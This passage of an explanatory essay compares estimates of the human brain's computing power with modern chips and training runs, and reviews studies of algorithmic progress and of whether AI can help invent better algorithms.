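Moravec's estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina, which is doubtful. A more common method is to count the signals that pass through synapses. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used several methods, including this one, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. For Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the calculation has three parts:

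- A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second on average, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes pass through synapses every second.
- Working out the effect of one spike at one synapse takes between 1 and 100 FLOP.

Multiplying these gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These estimates are for matching the brain's abilities, and emulating its cells may take much more computation. He also warned that a computer would need enough memory with fast enough access, and that the right software might be very hard to create.

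| Brain or machine | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Cray-1 supercomputer (1976) | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| Brain, Moravec's estimate | 10¹⁴ |
| Brain, Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| RTX 4090 gaming card (2022) | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Nvidia B200 data-centre chip (2024) | about 2 × 10¹⁵, at low precision |
| Fugaku supercomputer (2020) | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

One modern data-centre chip therefore exceeds Carlsmith's middle figure, and companies use such chips by the tens of thousands.

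Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to use something like the cortex's learning algorithm, argues for the bottom of the range. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he prefers the lower figures for synapses and firing rates, and thinks one FLOP per spike is plenty because much of what a synapse does may be simple logic. He concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough. He gives a 75% chance that one PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once people had found the algorithm and spent a few years making it efficient.

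Byrnes also thinks engineers could cut the computation by perhaps another factor of 100 by running the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out, though he admits he has not justified this number. He compares this to emulating a video game console. The Super Nintendo, released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. An emulator designed to imitate it perfectly struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Rougher emulators had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. If brains are similar, a faithful emulation would be one of the most computationally demanding ways to get a brain's abilities.

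A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the brain's operations are sparse. At any moment, nearly all synapses are idle, and the active ones are scattered. Graphics chips reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s only when they multiply large tables of mostly nonzero numbers, so an algorithm like the brain's might run on them far more slowly than that figure suggests.

Memory is another weak point. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit on the card. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, too much for the card, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes thinks that storing something for every synapse might take 10 to 100 terabytes. But he has kept his headline estimate.

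### A lifetime of computing and a training run

These estimates are for running a trained system, and training usually takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

A brain learns while it runs, so the comparable figure for a person is all the computing the brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. For a network like Llama 3.1, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of text. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so Meta used

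6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly 40 times the person's total. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, however, the person's total is 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the model's. Meta trained the model in 2024. Companies have published little about the size of their training runs since then, but the computing power used in notable runs had been growing by a factor of four or five each year.

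So unless the brain's computing power is near the top of Carlsmith's range, companies already use more computation to train a model than a brain uses in thirty years. Llama 3.1 still could not learn a job while doing it, which suggests that it lacked something other than computing power. But the comparison leaves out evolution, which over hundreds of millions of years shaped the brain's starting design and methods of learning.

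### Yudkowsky's objection to forecasting from the brain

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figures in a 2020 forecast of when companies could afford to train AI systems capable of transforming the world. Her comparisons with biology included the computation in a human lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

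Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized this way of forecasting in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that an AGI will not work the way a brain or evolution does and will therefore use computation differently, so the amount the brain uses is almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because a lack of power isn't what is holding them back.

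The gap between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ supports him, because a forecaster who can choose between such different comparisons can get almost any date. Even so, the brain's computing power is a useful upper limit on what intelligence requires. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then some algorithm produces human intelligence with that much computing power. This doesn't show that people will find that algorithm, or one as efficient.

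Yudkowsky thinks AGI requires very little computing power. Byrnes quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Yudkowsky also would not be surprised if people eventually got AGI onto a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written argument for the 286 claim. He finds it plausible that a 286 would be too slow to do even a few operations on each pixel of live video, and he doubts that the 16 megabytes of memory it can address could hold enough knowledge of the world.

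### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress, the computation that better algorithms have saved so far, instead of guessing what an unknown algorithm would need. Suppose a method from 2020 needs 10²¹ FLOP to train a language model to a certain loss (the model's average penalty for predicting the next token badly), and a method from 2023 needs only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The newer method is 25 times as efficient, so efficiency rose by a factor of about 2.9 per year.

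Suppose a company adopts the new method and also increases its training from 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP. It gets a model that would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method, 2,500 times the original amount. Computing power contributed a factor of 100 and the algorithm a factor of 25. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms, which attributes 59% of the gain to computing power and 41% to the algorithm.

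In a 2024 study of hundreds of language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Moore's law would give only a factor of 32 over ten years. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect several other estimates, which range from a 1.5-fold gain a year for small models to a 10-fold gain a year when researchers count every stage of training. They also report that the time it takes to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, so a run that would have taken a week would take about 14 minutes.

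Loss is a poor way to compare models that learned from different texts, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores. They fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with the formula

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula puts every model on one scale, even if no two took the same tests. The resulting estimate of algorithmic progress was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. But one number can't describe a model completely. Some Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

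### Gains that depend on scale

The calculation for the company assumed that the new method was 25 times as efficient at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while investigating which inventions were responsible for the factor of 22,000.

The researchers first replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones, such as the way the network marks word order and the rule that adjusts its weights, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was standard before transformers. Multiplying all the separate savings predicted that the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 7.9. The improvements partly overlap, so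 studies that multiply them together exaggerate progress.

Gundlach and colleagues then added other researchers' estimates for three improvements they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. The total was still below 100, leaving a factor of at least 290 unexplained.

To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. For each design, they fitted a curve of the form

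loss = 1.9 + a / Cᵇ

C is now the computation used in training, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent b sets how quickly more computation reduces the loss above 1.9. It was larger for transformers than for LSTMs.

A difference in b makes one method's advantage grow with scale. Suppose two methods start out needing the same amount of computation, and each step down in loss takes 20 times as much computation as the last with the old method and 10 times as much with the new one. After one step, the new method needs half as much computation as the old one. After five steps, it needs 1/32 as much, without any change to either method.

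In the experiments, the LSTM's disadvantage grew as the loss fell. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer when the loss was 3.4 above the floor of 1.9, and 29 times as much when the loss was 2.5 above the floor. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to about 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, and estimated that LSTMs would need 352 times as much computation as early transformers.

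Another gain that depended on scale came from a correction. In 2020 a team at OpenAI recommended that as companies increased their computing power, they should spend most of the increase on larger networks. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that the amount of text should grow as fast as the network. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this change was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023, if developers had really been following the earlier advice. All the other improvements together were worth 2.6. The total is

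352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

and they give it more exactly as 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of it. For small training runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20, less than what Moore's law provides in a decade.

These results also imply that the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Suppose companies keep training larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design and invent nothing else. Their efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because larger runs widen the gap, but it would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

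The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change it a lot. Few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before companies began to train LLMs heavily by reinforcement learning. But the direct measurements already show the gap widening.

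The transformer's value depended on how much computing power a company had. A company that still used LSTMs in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more computation to match rivals that used transformers, but the transformer would have helped a company with a small computer much less. Dividing the credit between computing power and the algorithm makes sense only if the algorithm's value is the same at every scale, so the 88% shouldn't be read as hardware's share.

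### The reply that researchers found what they were looking for

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. They contrast two simple models of how capability, C, depends on the quality of algorithms, A, and training computation, T:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the first model, a better algorithm always helps. In the second, it helps only if there is enough computation. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 has no further effect. The second model is meant as an extreme case. If it held, someone could discover a perfect algorithm for AGI and have no computer powerful enough to benefit from it.

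But the evidence has another possible explanation. Researchers may have developed methods for large computers because they knew that computers were getting larger. They had little reason to look for algorithms that made the most of a small, fixed amount of computation. If computing power had stopped growing, they might have looked for such algorithms and found them. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the tendency of inventors to work on whatever their circumstances make profitable.

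The GPT-2 example gives this reply some support. GPT-2 was already a transformer and is small by present standards, yet people cut the time needed to match it by a factor of 700. In the ablations, the changes to transformers since 2017 saved far less. But the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Training time also falls when programmers make better use of a chip without reducing the number of operations, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in data. A fairer test would be to give several teams the same small budget for years and compare their progress with that of teams whose budgets kept growing.

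### Whether AI can find better algorithms

If the hard part is the algorithm, AI systems that could invent algorithms might find it. Cunningham and colleagues find mixed results in recent system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. The models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they solve few complex debugging problems. These problems also differ from the ones that come up when a company trains a real model. In Anthropic's published comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

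The agents' advantage on optimisation problems may not last when people have more time and money. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1% of improvement costs roughly $2,500 when people do the work. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but they made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, seemingly because they had run out of easy improvements.

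Even modest help from AI can add up when a company uses it everywhere. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures show how heavily the companies use AI, but neither measures how much their algorithms improved as a result.

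Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate when this kind of help would make progress accelerate without any growth in computing power or staff. They measured capability with an index from Epoch AI on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By their rough estimate, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that an AI model had made them four times as productive, after about 16 points of progress since early 2025. The gain per point, g, is then given by

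(1 + g)¹⁶ = 4

so g is about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

Inventing algorithms takes hardware too. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. Small experiments may also fail to identify the best ideas, since a method like the transformer shows much of its advantage only at large scale. Even brilliant AI researchers might therefore have to wait for computers to test their ideas.

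### How much of the original claim survives

Turing was right that hardware would not be enough. By most of these estimates, chips with as much computing power as the brain have been on sale for years, and people still had to find a way to use them. Faster chips would have done much less for AI if everyone had kept using the methods of 2012. Turing was also right that a short learning program could replace a billion digits of handwritten instructions, but the learning programs people have found need far more storage and training than he allowed for.

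McCarthy's claim about the computers of the 1970s has much less support. A Cray-1 running at full speed for a year would do about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. Gundlach and colleagues think that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about twice that amount, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold gain. Even the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain is about 60,000 times the speed of a Cray-1. Someone may yet discover an algorithm that would have made such a machine intelligent, but nobody has evidence that one exists.

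Byrnes's claim is easier to defend because it requires only an algorithm about as efficient as the brain's. If he is right, studying the brain might be a good way to find that algorithm. But the largest measured gain so far has come from replacing LSTMs, which are recurrent like the brain, with non-recurrent transformers.
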